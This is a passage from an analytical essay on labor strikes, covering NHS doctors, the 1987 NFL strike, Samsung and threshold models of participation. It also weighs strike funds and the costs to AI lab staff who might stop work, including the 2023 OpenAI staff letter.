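A union can announce a strike authorization without saying how many members voted for it. On 2 September 2026, SEIU-United Service Workers West announced that security officers who guard AI companies in California had authorized a strike against the contractors that employ them. The figure of 14,000 in news headlines about the vote is the number of guards the union represents, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026). The union's own announcement, Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026), gives no tally or turnout.

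*SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026) reports that about 80 guards and union representatives gathered that day to authorize the strike, but the union describes the gathering as a rally to announce an authorization. If the people there made the decision, they were about 0.6% of the guards. If members had voted earlier, the union chose not to publish the numbers. Either way, an employer could not have judged the guards' support from the vote.

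One of the contractors' clients had reacted before the authorization. In late August, Allied Universal, which supplies guards to Anthropic, warned of a possible strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The News International reported that the union said it had neither authorized a strike nor threatened one for those days. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* argues that the precaution would have removed almost all the effect of a walkout. A guard's absence matters less in an empty building, so the episode gave the union some evidence that clients were nervous and that they could cope for a couple of days.

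Talks had begun in April. The contractors first offered a raise of 25 cents over four years, according to the union, and by mid-September the offer was 65 cents over two years. The guards wanted a path to $30 an hour, in an industry where the median wage in California is about $20. On 15 September the union gave 72 hours' notice, leaving two more days for negotiation. It accused some contractors of bargaining in bad faith, watching employees and punishing them for union activity. It therefore called the action an unfair-labor-practice strike, a category that affects whether strikers can get their jobs back.

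On Friday 18 September, 16 days after the announcement, KQED reported that thousands of guards had walked out across California. "Thousands" could mean anything from a seventh of the guards to nearly all of them. But the walkout is far better evidence of support than the authorization was, because each guard who walked out gave up pay.

### Research strikes and a one-person sick-out at DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind have discussed "research strikes", in which they would hold back research without walking out altogether. This would appeal to people who don't want to abandon every colleague and project at once. Strikers could also stop only the work that worries them and continue other work, such as security fixes.

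A research strike is harder to verify than a walkout. Good research comes irregularly, and a manager may be unable to tell a researcher who has stopped trying from one who is having a bad month. Her fellow strikers can't tell either, so she can break her promise to strike without anyone finding out. Loyalty and embarrassment might keep people to a public promise, but they would have much less force here.

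Staff who did this might also lose pay or legal protection. In Britain, a union's ballot paper would need to ask about action short of a strike, and an employer that refuses to accept partial work can sometimes withhold all of an employee's pay. American law generally gives partial strikes less protection than full ones. A clearer version would name particular projects and have staff tell their managers openly that they had stopped working on them.

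Sofia Liguori co-organized a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office in February 2026, according to HR NEWS. In April, the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon, she began what she called a personal sick-out. A lawful union strike would have taken about a month to start, because the union would have had to give the company a week's notice of the ballot, allow perhaps two weeks for voting by post, and then give ten days' notice of the strike. By acting alone, she could respond immediately, but she had no way of knowing who would have joined her.

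By October, Liguori regretted that DeepMind's staff had not gone on strike, but her own account gives reason to doubt that they would have voted for one. She told The Intercept that colleagues broadly opposed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but disagreed much more about military use of AI in general, and that many accepted the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. A ballot on all military work might have divided the staff, while one limited to autonomous weapons and surveillance could have won much more support. Organizers could have tested both wordings in an anonymous survey before asking anyone to strike.

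She still believes that staff who build and maintain AI systems have great leverage. She told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford strikes, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike." The organizers who remain at DeepMind are asking for a narrower measure, a union contract clause that would let employees refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. An employee could use that right without waiting for a vote, but the company could give the work to someone else unless enough of her colleagues also refused.

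## How many strike once the strike is called

England's hospitals have produced the best public record of how many workers strike after voting to. Resident doctors, known as junior doctors until 2024, are qualified doctors still in training. Their union, the British Medical Association (BMA), called 15 rounds of strikes between March 2023 and April 2026. For each round, hospital trusts reported how many staff were absent because of the strike, and NHS England, which oversees the health service, published the totals. According to NHS England's *Preparedness for potential industrial action in the NHS*, these figures are provisional and not all trusts supply them.

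Support for a strike can look very different depending on who is counted. In the BMA's ballot of early 2026, about 93% of those who voted said yes. Turnout was only 52.5%, so yes voters made up 49% of members. They made up about a third of all 81,000 resident doctors, since many don't belong to the BMA. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Resident doctor strikes* (2026) uses the two lower figures to argue that most doctors didn't vote to strike.

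Support and absences have both fallen since 2023. The turnout figures in the table come from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Resident doctor strikes* (2025), and the absence figures come from NHS England's announcements.

| Ballot result | Turnout | Yes, of those voting | Yes, of those entitled to vote | Staff absent in a strike under that ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 77.5% | 98% | 76% | 27,361 on the busiest day, April 2023 |
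| March 2024 | 61.9% | 98% | 61% | 23,001 on the busiest day, June–July 2024 |
| July 2025 | 55.3% | 90% | 50% | 16,162 a day on average, July 2025 |

The last column mixes the busiest day with an average, so it exaggerates the fall. Personnel Today made a fairer comparison for 2023, using only the 141 of 268 trusts that had reported on every strike day. Average weekday absences in those trusts fell 29% under a single ballot, from 23,410 in March to 16,621 in July.

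NHS England claimed in *NHS protected thousands more appointments during doctors strike* (2025) that 1,243 (7.5%) fewer doctors struck in July 2025 than in the previous round a year earlier. If those are daily averages, about 15,300 doctors struck per day in July. In November NHS England put the July average at 16,162, an upward revision two-thirds the size of the fall it had announced.

### What the absence counts leave out

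Full Fact's *Did most resident doctors vote to strike?* reports that 26,766 of the 53,766 doctors entitled to vote in the July 2025 ballot voted yes. An average of 16,162 absences is 60% of the yes votes, which makes it look as though four in ten yes voters broke their word.

That conclusion would be wrong, because hospitals can only count someone as a striker on a day when she was due at work. In January 2016, junior doctors held a one-day strike that exempted emergency care. *Sixty seconds on . . . striking junior doctors* (O'Dowd, 2016) reports NHS England's estimate that 26,000 were due at work and 52.6% of them stayed away. England then had about 55,000 junior doctors, so roughly half were due on a given day. The share due at work may have been higher in July 2025, when NHS England said that less than a third of resident doctors had struck. If it was dividing by those due at work, nearly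 two-thirds of the 77,000 must have been due.

If between half and two-thirds of the yes voters were due at work on an average strike day, that is 13,400 to 17,800 people, and the 16,162 absences equal 91% to 121% of them. Either nearly every yes voter on duty struck, or doctors who hadn't voted yes made up for those who went in. The second seems more likely, because about 23,500 resident doctors had no vote in the BMA's ballot and British law lets employees outside the union join a lawful strike. More people can therefore strike than voted yes, although usually fewer do.

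The BMA objects to the counts for related reasons. Its spokesman, quoted in Health Policy Insight, cited complex work patterns, on-call schedules, a strike that ran across a weekend, and the annual leave many doctors take in July. A doctor on holiday who supports the strike doesn't appear in the figures, and neither does an unfilled post. Phillips (2025) points out in *Completely Unreasonable*, a think tank paper critical of the strikes, that doctors have no duty to tell a hospital in advance whether they will strike. Hospitals have to work out afterwards why someone was missing.

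Participation also changed without a new vote across the three strikes held under the July 2025 ballot. Average daily absences were 16,162 in July and 17,236 in November, according to NHS England's *NHS maintained almost all care for patients during doctors' strike* (2025), and The Independent reported 19,120 for December. Hospitals schedule more doctors in winter, which explains part of the increase. But a rise of 18% in five months suggests that a ballot result doesn't determine how many people will strike.

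A doctor who strikes loses pay and may also have to train for longer, because strike days count as absence from training. NHS England's *Industrial action by BMA resident doctors* (2025) reminded hospitals that 14 days away in 12 months triggers a review of whether a doctor needs more training time. A doctor who worked only weekdays and joined every strike from July 2025 to April 2026 would have missed 13 days. One day off sick would then have triggered the review, which gives even a committed striker a reason to skip the next round.

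### The football players who went back

On 22 September 1987 the players of the National Football League (NFL), among the best-paid employees in the United States, struck for free agency, the right to move to another team when a contract ends. In the preceding months, between 93% and 95% of them had voted to authorize a strike, in secret ballots on all 28 teams. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Membership, Not Leadership, Collapsed*, none went back on that vote until the strike began. A record survives of who returned to work, and when.

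The owners canceled one weekend of games, then hired replacement players and counted the new games in the season's standings. The union had 1,585 players, and they returned as follows:

| Day of the strike | Date | Players back at work | Share of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 September | 38 | 2.4% |
| 16 | 7 October | 129 | 8% |
| 20 | 11 October | 140 | 9% |
| 23 | 14 October | 260 | 16% |

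The union ended the strike on day 24 without winning any of its demands, but its members gained free agency in 1993 after years of lawsuits.

Strikers returned in bursts around deadlines. A striker had to report by a weekly deadline to be paid for that weekend's game, and by day 16 that deadline was on Wednesdays. Of the 260 players who returned, 109 did so on the last Wednesday.

Two well-known defensive players crossed the picket line on the second day. Of the first 38 players to return, 11 were on their teams' injured lists. Others in the early group were under financial pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Danny White, Three More NFL Standouts Cross Picket Lines* reports that White, the Dallas Cowboys' quarterback, said he couldn't miss another weekly paycheck of about $45,000 while his manufacturing business was $250,000 in debt. His teammate Tony Dorsett had received a letter warning that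 he could lose his annuity, and told reporters his mind had been made up for him.

Players then began returning in groups. On day 16, 12 San Francisco 49ers went back together, including the quarterback Joe Montana. Lawrence Taylor of the New York Giants, the league's outstanding player the year before, went to his team's stadium that day but left after a meeting (Los Angeles Times, *As Talks Go On, Montana and 11 49ers Go Back*). He returned a week later, when the Giants had lost every game and he estimated that the strike had cost him $162,000.

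On the last full day, 84% of the players were still out. About 94% had voted yes, so the retention rate was roughly 89%, better than the unions in the card studies managed for a secret ballot. The strike collapsed anyway because the teams could field players every week, the television networks kept broadcasting, and a few dozen famous players attracted far more attention than 1,300 others on picket lines. The players' union, the NFLPA, adds in its own history, *The Irreplaceable Players of the 1987 Strike*, that players lost an average of $15,000 a game and had no strike fund.

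The rate varied widely between teams. Nobody from the Washington team crossed, while 26 Los Angeles Raiders did, in a league that averaged 57 union members per team. The Dallas Cowboys' *A Divisive Time* gives final totals of 24 for the Los Angeles Rams, 22 for the St. Louis Cardinals and 21 for the Cowboys. Together with the Raiders, these teams accounted for more than a third of all returns.

Local opinion may have mattered. In Philadelphia, a strong union city, more than 4,000 union members joined the players outside one game. In Dallas, 82% of respondents to a newspaper poll supported the owners, as Didinger recalls in *1987 NFL strike added another chapter to Eagles-Cowboys rivalry*.

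### A third of the yes votes at Samsung

A more recent case comes from a technology company, the South Korean chip and phone maker Samsung Electronics. In April 2024 about 20,300 of its union members voted to strike, more than 97% of those who voted and 74% of those eligible. When the largest union called the company's first full strike that July, it counted about 6,500 participants, or about one for every three yes votes.

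Samsung said production had not suffered, which is plausible for highly automated chip plants. About four weeks later, the union told its members to go back to work without an agreement. The union's count probably wasn't too low, since a union has good reason to report a large number.

Football players may have kept their word so much better than Samsung's staff because a football team is small, its members know each other well, and a player who crosses the picket line will be in the newspaper. In a company of more than 120,000 people, an employee who stays at her desk may never have heard who was striking. An AI lab with 1,000 staff falls somewhere between the two.

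### How each person's choice depends on the others

Economists have studied the football strike because it left a dated record of individual choices. In *Difficult Choices*, Gramm and Schnell (1994) followed players through the strike and estimated what made them more likely to cross the picket line at a given point. Players' decisions depended on whether teammates had already crossed, how long they could expect their careers to last, how badly they needed immediate income, and how much they stood to gain from the union's demands. Nonwhite players were less willing to cross if their team's union representative was also nonwhite, which suggests that it matters who asks players to stay out.

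The effect of teammates is hard to isolate, because players on one team also share a coach, a city and a win-loss record. But two older theories predict such an effect and explain why a strike can look solid until shortly before it collapses.

Robin Naylor, a British economist, asked why anyone strikes when they could stay at work and still get the raise. In *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs* (1989), building on work by George Akerlof, he proposed that workers share a custom of not working during a strike, and that someone who breaks it loses standing with colleagues. The loss is greater when more colleagues keep the custom.

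In a simplified version with invented numbers, each day on strike costs a worker $160. If she goes to work instead, she feels a shame that she would pay some amount to avoid. That amount is the share of her colleagues on strike multiplied by her personal sensitivity, which is spread evenly across the workforce from zero to $1,000.

- If 80% are on strike, crossing is worse than staying out for anyone with a sensitivity above $200. That is 80% of the workforce, so the strike holds steady.
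- If 30% are on strike, the dividing line is $533, and 47% prefer to stay out. The strike grows, eventually to 80%.
- If 19% are on strike, the dividing line is $842, and only 16% prefer to stay out. At 16%, nobody's sensitivity is high enough, and the strike disappears.

The critical level here is 20%. The strike grows if more than that share of staff walk out at the start and collapses if fewer do, even though their preferences are the same in both cases. A union that opened with a tenth of the staff, hoping others would follow, would fail, but it would succeed if it waited until a quarter were ready to walk out.

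The cost of striking tends to rise as savings run out. If it reaches the equivalent of $210 a day, participation settles at 70%, and at $240 it settles at 60%. At $250 the stable level and the critical level meet at 50%, and any further increase ends the strike. Once participation has fallen from 80% to 60%, a further rise of just over $10 a day would therefore end the strike, though its leader might expect to have weeks left.

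The same arithmetic is discouraging for workplaces with no custom of striking. If the worker most sensitive to shame would pay only $600 to avoid it, no strike can survive a daily cost above $150.

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter had earlier described how people's decisions to act depend on what others do, without explaining where that dependence comes from. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and the rest follow one by one until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would be alone. The two crowds differ by only one person's threshold, so a survey would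 find almost the same average opinions in both.

This also works in reverse during a strike. Suppose ten people are out, and most will return once enough others have. Ana will go back whatever happens. Ben will return once one person has, and Carla once two have. The next six will return once four, five, six, seven, eight and nine people are back, respectively, and Jo does not intend to return.

Ana, Ben and Carla go back, but the next person will return only after four others have. Seven people are still out and the strike looks stable. Then Jo, the most committed of the ten, gets a letter saying that she may lose a large deferred bonus, and she returns. Frightening her alone is enough to end the strike, because hers is the fourth return and the others then follow one by one until all ten are at work.

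The NFL owners sent such letters. The big jump on the last Wednesday fits this kind of cascade, but it could have a simpler explanation, which is that many players separately decided they couldn't miss a fourth paycheck. Press reports that a settlement was near could also have led players to return, because someone who expects a strike to end soon gains little by staying out.

In either model people act on what they believe about others, so both sides can use the daily count to influence turnout. During the football strike, the owners' negotiating body released the number of returning players, and the union replied that about 1,500 were still out. Midway through the November 2025 strike, NHS England's chief executive told hospitals there were early signs that fewer doctors were striking than in any of the previous 12 rounds, according to Healthcare Management's *Resident doctor strike turnout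 is down, NHS chief says*. The final average turnout was higher than in July, so the early report would have misled any doctor who was using it to decide whether to strike.

### Fines and shame

American unions can punish members who cross a picket line. In NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers (1967), the Supreme Court held that a union could fine them and sue to collect. Unions can fine only members, though, and in a 1972 case involving textile workers the Court held that a union could not fine people who had resigned from the union before they went back to work. Some unions then banned resignations during strikes, but in Pattern Makers' League v. NLRB (1985) the Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's view that unions could not enforce such a ban.

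A striker who knows the rules can therefore resign from the union in the evening, cross the picket line the next morning and owe no fine. Fines mostly fall on members who didn't seek advice. They may still deter some members, because resigning is a formal step that colleagues can find out about and means losing a vote on the contract.

Since 1988, British law has barred unions from fining, expelling or otherwise disciplining members who refuse to strike, even after a properly conducted ballot. The BMA's strikes have therefore depended on members' conviction and on what their colleagues think.

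Shame can be a strong deterrent to strikebreaking in a small profession. During the American screenwriters' strike of 2007–08, about 10,500 guild members were on strike, and 28 writers gave up full membership so that they could work. The guild later published their names. The count of 28 leaves out anyone who wrote secretly, but it is very low for a strike that lasted 100 days. Screenwriters depend on one another for future jobs, so a reputation for crossing the picket line costs them income.

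A group without a union can't fine anyone or take away a vote or a membership that people value. Its members can only think less of someone, and only if they find out what she did.

### Finding out who will act before the strike

Jane McAlevey, an American union organizer, argued in *No Shortcuts* (2016) that a union should know its strength before it calls a strike. She recommended structure tests, which are small public actions where organizers check who took part against a list of everyone in the workplace.

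The first test might be a petition that people sign and deliver to management together. In later, harder tests, workers might let the union print their photographs on a poster, wear a sticker on an agreed day, or fill the room at a bargaining session. Organizers set a short deadline and record who collected the signatures as well as who signed, because they also want to learn whether the people they regard as leaders can persuade their colleagues. If a department falls short, they do more organizing there and repeat the test before trying a harder one. For a strike, McAlevey wanted participation of about 90%.

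The reasoning fits the evidence on strikes well. A test makes support visible, so people with high thresholds learn that others will act. Taking part also requires some sacrifice, which voting for a strike doesn't. And a test measures each department separately, which would have been useful in 1987, when the average yes vote was 94% but nobody in Washington crossed the picket line and nearly half the Raiders did.

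There is little direct evidence that the tests predict participation. McAlevey relied on case histories of campaigns, often successful ones. A favorite example is the Chicago teachers' union, which held a practice vote in the schools in 2012, won yes votes from about 90% of all members in the official ballot, and struck that September with very few teachers crossing the picket line. But unions that do badly on their tests tend not to strike, so nobody sees how many of their members would have walked out. Strong unions may also find both the tests and the strike easy, in which case the tests would only confirm strength that was already clear from other signs.

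A better study would compare the list of people who took part in each test with the list of people who later struck at the same workplace. Unions often have both lists but have good reason to keep them private.

The football strike offers a small and discouraging example of that comparison. Early in the strike, Sports Illustrated named 16 players who turned up on the Cowboys' picket line twice a day, all week. At least two of them, Dorsett and the defensive lineman Kevin Brooks, had returned to work by day 16, after warnings that they might lose deferred pay. Picketing in front of cameras is a harder test than wearing a sticker, but it didn't show how the two men would respond to a later threat to their pay. Out of respect for his team's owner, the Denver quarterback John Elway refused to picket, but on day 9 he also refused to cross the picket line. "I'm going to go the way we voted as a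 team," he told reporters.

The BMA ran something a little like a test in December 2025, when it polled doctors on whether to go ahead with a strike after a new government offer. Turnout was 65%, ten points higher than in the July ballot, and 83% wanted to continue, according to *Resident doctors reject offer* (Tonkin, 2025). The strike began two days later, and average absences were 11% higher than in November. The poll wasn't a structure test in McAlevey's sense, because answering was private and required no sacrifice, and one case proves little. Still, it gave a more current measure of support than the five-month-old ballot.

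Organizers of a conditional pledge could use structure tests more easily than unions' legal procedures, because the tests require no recognition or official ballot. The last test before the count should resemble the planned action as closely as possible. If signers are supposed to stop work for a month, organizers will learn more from a one-hour stoppage than from collecting more signatures, though even an hour exposes people to retaliation.

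### When a strike is failing

Organizers look for trouble in small changes before it reaches the totals. These are common signs and the usual responses:

| Sign | What organizers do |
|---|---|
| Regular pickets stop turning up | Have a close colleague call each of them the same evening |
| People ask about a payday, a deadline or a letter from the company | Talk to everyone affected before the date, and have a lawyer check the threat |
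| A respected colleague says she may go back | Ask her to put her case to the group and wait for its decision |
| One team returns while others hold | Send strikers from a strong team to meet the people who are left |
| The company announces how many have returned | Publish a count that somebody outside the union has checked |
| Work continues almost as normal | Change the timing or target of the strike, or settle |

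Organizers fear the third sign most, because a well-known person who returns to work can lead many others to do the same. The meeting gives her a chance to change her mind, and if she persuades the group instead, they can return together. That can still hurt the strike, as the 12 San Francisco players showed, but it keeps anyone in the group from being left on strike alone.

Strikers need a quick response when a company threatens them. The football union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board over the letters to Dorsett and White, and its lawyer said that players who received threats could sue for free agency. Even if this was sound legal advice, a player facing a Wednesday deadline couldn't wait for a court to rule. Money would have helped more, but the union had none to give. American employers can also hire permanent replacements in some strikes, so a striker who waits too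 long may find her job filled.

The last sign in the table can appear while participation is still growing. In the doctors' early strikes, hospitals postponed most of their non-urgent care. By July 2025, after more than two years of learning to cope, they were carrying out 93% of planned care during a strike. In November they carried out more than 95%, although more doctors were absent. Raising participation further would have gained the BMA less and less, and in June 2026 its members voted to accept a deal (Department of Health and Social Care, *Resident doctors agree deal with Government to end strikes*, 2026).

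Leaders who conclude that a strike is lost still have to choose which day to end it. The football union's leaders sent their members back on Thursday 15 October 1987, a day after the league's deadline for strikers to return in time for that weekend's games. The 260 players who had already crossed the picket line were eligible to play. The league barred the 1,325 who were still on strike at the deadline from those games and didn't pay them. The National Labor Relations Board (1992) later examined the deadline.

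## Paying people who stop work

The football players who struck in 1987 had no strike fund. The United Auto Workers has one of the largest in the United States and publishes its rules for paying strikers.

### How a strike fund pays

UAW members with the right to strike usually pay monthly dues of 2.5 hours' wages. UAW's *Your Dues at Work* (2023) explains that half an hour's wages go entirely to the strike fund, along with a share of the rest. A member who earns $40 an hour pays $100 a month, including $20 for that half hour. Those $20 payments would take more than two years to cover one week of her own strike pay. The fund works because few members strike in any year while the rest keep paying in.

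Under the old rules, dues would have dropped to two hours' wages once the strike fund passed $850 million, a level it had almost reached by June 2026. That month, about two-thirds of the delegates to the UAW's convention voted to keep the higher rate until the fund holds $1.3 billion, according to Labor Notes' *Auto Worker Delegates Back Union's Fighting Direction at UAW Convention* (2026). Delegates also raised strike pay from $500 to $550 a week (UAW, 2026). Strike pay was $200 a week in early 2019, before an increase to $250 that Michigan Public (2019) said might make members more willing to approve a strike.

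Under the UAW's guidance for strikers, a member qualifies for strike benefits if she is up to date with her dues on the day before the strike, is on the active payroll when it begins, and takes part in it, for example by picketing. She receives a fifth of the weekly rate for each weekday's pay she misses, starting on the first day. Until 2022, UAW strikers received nothing for the first week. The fund also pays for medical care and prescriptions, but not for dental or vision care. She can take another job, but she loses the weekly payment if that job pays $500 or more. If she crosses the picket line, all her benefits stop immediately.

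Because the union pays only people who take part, its payment records also show who is still on strike. During a strike at the University of California, academic workers had to picket 20 hours a week to receive $400, according to Fair UC Now's *Strike Assistance*. Student researchers still negotiating their first contract could enroll once they had signed a card. UAW members don't normally pay dues until they have a contract, so the union was willing to support people who had paid it little or nothing. Staff at an AI lab who joined an established union might get similar help.

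Strike pay is meant to cover basic expenses. In 2023, the best-paid assembly workers earned about $32 an hour, so strike pay of $500 a week replaced a little under 40% of their normal wages. That year's settlements added about $100 for each day on strike, according to the Ilitch School of Business' *UAW deals would pay workers who were on strike, laid-off*. Together, the two payments came to more than three-quarters of normal pay, but workers could not count on the extra money when they walked out.

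### How long the money lasts

About 150,000 people work under the union's contracts with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which expire in 2028. If all of them went on strike and the union paid each $550 a week, it would spend $82.5 million a week, and a strike fund of $850 million would last just over ten weeks. AP's *Workers are on strike at all 3 Detroit auto makers* (2023) estimated that the $825 million the union had then would last about 11 weeks.

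Both estimates leave out health cover. Assuming that costs the fund $350 a week per striker, the money would last just over six weeks. Reducing the number of strikers makes far more difference than enlarging the fund. If only 13,000 members walked out, as on the first day of the 2023 strike, $850 million would cover their weekly strike pay for more than two years.

### Whether strike pay produces more strikers or longer strikes

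In theory, strike pay should raise participation. In the simplified version of Naylor's model, 80% of staff stayed on strike when each day cost them $160. Strike pay at the UAW's present rate of $110 a day would cut that cost to $50. Participation would then settle at about 95%, and a strike could survive if it started with just over 5% of the staff, instead of just over 20%.

Economists have mostly studied how often and how long people strike, not whether strike pay makes individual workers more likely to join. *On Strike Insurance* (Goerke and Schnabel, 2002) compared 16 developed countries between 1970 and 1996 and found that strike volume tended to be lower where unions offered strike pay. Strike volume is the number of strikes multiplied by their length and the number of workers involved. This is weak evidence about what would happen in any one workplace, because the study recorded whether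 strike pay existed but not how generous it was, and countries with union funds may also bargain differently. Strikes could also have been longer but rarer in the countries with lower volume.

Studies of American unions have produced conflicting results. Skeels and McGrath, in *The Effect of Union Financial Strength and Liquidity on Strike Propensities*, found that unions with more of their assets in cash or easily sold investments were more likely to strike. Goerke and Schnabel cite a 1997 paper by the same two researchers as finding the opposite. Even a consistent link would be hard to interpret, because a union that expects a strike has reason to move its money into cash.

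Unemployment benefits offer another test, because some American states pay them to strikers. Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern (1992), in *Unemployment Insurance and Strikes*, compared states between 1960 and 1974 and found good evidence that rules on these payments affected strike activity. Their theory was that strikes become more common when the combined cost to workers and employer falls. If the employer eventually pays for the benefits through higher taxes, the combined cost stays the same, so benefits should increase strikes only when the money comes from outside the dispute.

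They measured that outside money as *B*[1 − *m* + *t*/(1 − *t*)], where *B* is the weekly benefit, *m* is the share of it that the employer eventually pays, and *t* is the worker's tax rate. Suppose the benefit was $100, the employer's share was 62% and the worker's tax rate was 20%. Benefits were untaxed at the time, so the $100 was worth as much to the worker as $125 in wages before tax. The employer paid $62 of that, and the other $63 came from everyone else.

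For AI labs, this theory predicts that a fund paid for by outside donors would encourage strikes more than one funded from staff salaries. But Hutchens and colleagues acknowledge that better support for strikers may frighten an employer into settling, which would reduce strikes. Their data are more than fifty years old and show only state totals. Overall, the research gives no reliable estimate of how many more people would stop work if they were paid to.

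### What the employer can see

Suppose a strike would cost a company $10 million a week, and meeting the union's demands would cost $50 million. If managers expect the strikers to give up after three weeks, they will refuse, because waiting would cost only $30 million. If a strike fund convinces them that the strikers can hold out for ten weeks, waiting would cost $100 million, so they do better to settle before anyone walks out, and the fund doesn't have to pay anyone.

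The UAW makes this argument to its members, telling them that a well-funded strike fund "puts employers on notice". Managers can check the balance because American unions file annual accounts with the Labor Department. At Daimler Truck in 2024, the union's president gave managers ten minutes to sign a list of demands, and they agreed to a deal two hours before the contract expired. Labor Notes attributes the deal to managers knowing the threat was real. But the union had struck the three Detroit carmakers six months earlier, which probably persuaded Daimler at least as much as the strike fund did.

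The union's 2025 accounts allow a less flattering explanation. *United Auto Workers financial report shows 2025 another bumper year* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), a hostile account, reports that the union collected $226.5 million in dues in 2025 and paid $8.5 million in strike pay. It argues that a large investment portfolio gives union leaders a reason to avoid strikes. Strike pay would also be low if employers were settling early, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

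The drawback of publishing a strike fund's balance is that managers can also calculate when the money will run out. In 2023 the union made its money last much longer by calling out workers at only a few plants at first.

### What AI lab staff would lose

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes letting signers choose how to stop work. The options it lists are vacation, a sabbatical, unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, and coming to work but refusing anything except safety projects. Someone on paid vacation needs no strike pay, but the company can refuse a request for leave, so a fund should plan for people who lose their pay.

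Salary is the easiest loss to replace. Most staff could manage without full pay for a few weeks, and many long-serving staff have savings, but a recent graduate with high rent may have almost none. Charities that helped striking Hollywood actors and writers in 2023 raised money from outside donors, including at least $1 million each from several film stars (The Conversation, 2023). A fund for AI staff could also rely on donors and pay only people who ask for help.

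**Unvested equity** is much harder to replace. AI labs pay staff partly in shares, or rights resembling shares, that become theirs ("vest") in installments, often over four years. Someone who leaves or is fired normally loses the installments that haven't vested. Depending on the contract, an absence may only delay vesting, but dismissal just before a vesting date can cost someone a year's worth of equity. Coxon gave up such a payment by leaving Anthropic two months early, which is only slightly longer than an eight-week stoppage.

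**Visa status** depends on keeping a job. A foreign specialist working for an American employer on an H-1B visa usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country if her job ends. Under federal immigration rules, joining a strike doesn't by itself end her status, so the 60 days start only if she resigns or the company dismisses her. If the company fires her on the first day of an eight-week stoppage, she has four days left to find a sponsor when it ends. She may also have to restart part of an application for permanent residence.

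A British employer must normally stop sponsoring a skilled worker who is absent without pay for more than four weeks in a year, but lawful industrial action is exempt. A DeepMind researcher on a sponsored visa could therefore join an eight-week official strike much more safely than she could take eight weeks off without pay under a private pledge.

**Legal costs** include advice before the stoppage and representation for anyone the company disciplines. These costs suit a fund because one law firm can advise everybody and only some people will need representation afterwards.

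### Two hundred people for eight weeks

Suppose 200 people at an AI lab stop work for eight weeks. All of the following figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a leading American lab:

- Each person earns a salary of $300,000 and needs $2,500 a week to live on.
- Health cover for a family costs $2,500 a month.
- Each person has $2 million in unvested equity, which vests at $500,000 a year.
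- Legal advice costs $2,000 each, and 20 people need a further $100,000 each for disputes.

A fund could cover living costs for all 200 people for $4 million and their health insurance for $1 million. Legal costs would add $2.4 million, for a total of $7.4 million, not counting equity. Paying the UAW's weekly rate instead of living costs would take only $880,000, but it wouldn't cover rent for many people in San Francisco. Replacing salaries in full would take $9.2 million.

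| What happens to equity | Value lost | Total, with living, health and legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting continues | None | $7.4 million |
| Everyone loses eight weeks of vesting | $15.4 million | $22.8 million |
| The company fires 20 people, and the rest lose eight weeks | $53.8 million | $61.2 million |
| The company fires all 200 | $400 million | $407.4 million |

The totals hold legal costs constant, although firing everyone would lead to more disputes. They also leave out the cost of finding jobs for visa holders.

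Staff could raise the $7.4 million themselves. If 1,000 colleagues on these salaries paid the UAW's rate of 2.5 hours' pay a month, they would collect about $4.3 million a year and reach the total in about 20 months. That may be too slow if AI systems soon start doing AI research. A single payment of $7,400 each would be quicker, and getting the money from a few wealthy donors would be quicker still.

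Nobody could reasonably save $400 million for this purpose, since that is nearly half the fund the UAW has built for its whole membership. A strike fund can also pool risk across workplaces because most members keep working while a few strike, whereas these 200 people would all lose their equity at once.

Even a donor with that much money should hesitate. Forfeited shares normally go back to the company, so the company would keep $400 million in equity while the donor paid the same amount in cash. Some signers might also prefer cash now to shares they can't easily sell, which would give them a reason to want to be fired. A fund could instead offer a smaller fixed payment, such as $100,000 to anyone fired, which would cost $20 million if the company fired all 200. This would help people through a job search, but each of them would still lose about $1.9 million.

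Much of the protection for equity therefore has to come from making dismissal less likely or from a settlement that restores vesting. Employees could make restored vesting a condition of returning to work, but they would get it only if the stoppage succeeded.

### Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff

Staff at a leading AI lab did once have an offer that covered nearly everything. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and would do so imminently unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman.

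Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that morning that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for every OpenAI employee. On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised roles that matched their compensation. Later that day, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return.

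Microsoft's offer worked like strike pay because it reduced what each signer stood to lose. It covered much more than any union's strike fund, since a matching job would replace salary and, if Microsoft kept its word, equity. Microsoft also had lawyers and could sponsor visas. If each of the 770 people held $2 million in equity, replacing it would have cost more than $1.5 billion. Microsoft never had to pay this because the board gave way.

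Few, if any, of the 700 resigned over the dismissal after signing, so the episode doesn't show how many would have followed through. Some staff later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft. Many also stood to lose money if Altman didn't return, because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the company's collapse would probably have ended the deal. They were therefore partly protecting their equity by signing, whereas signers of a safety pledge would be putting theirs at risk.

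Signers who want to slow AI development can't expect a similar offer from a rival company. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's researchers to continue the same work at Microsoft, but these signers would have promised not to make AI more powerful, which is the work a rival would want them to do.

### Non-profits that hire people who resign

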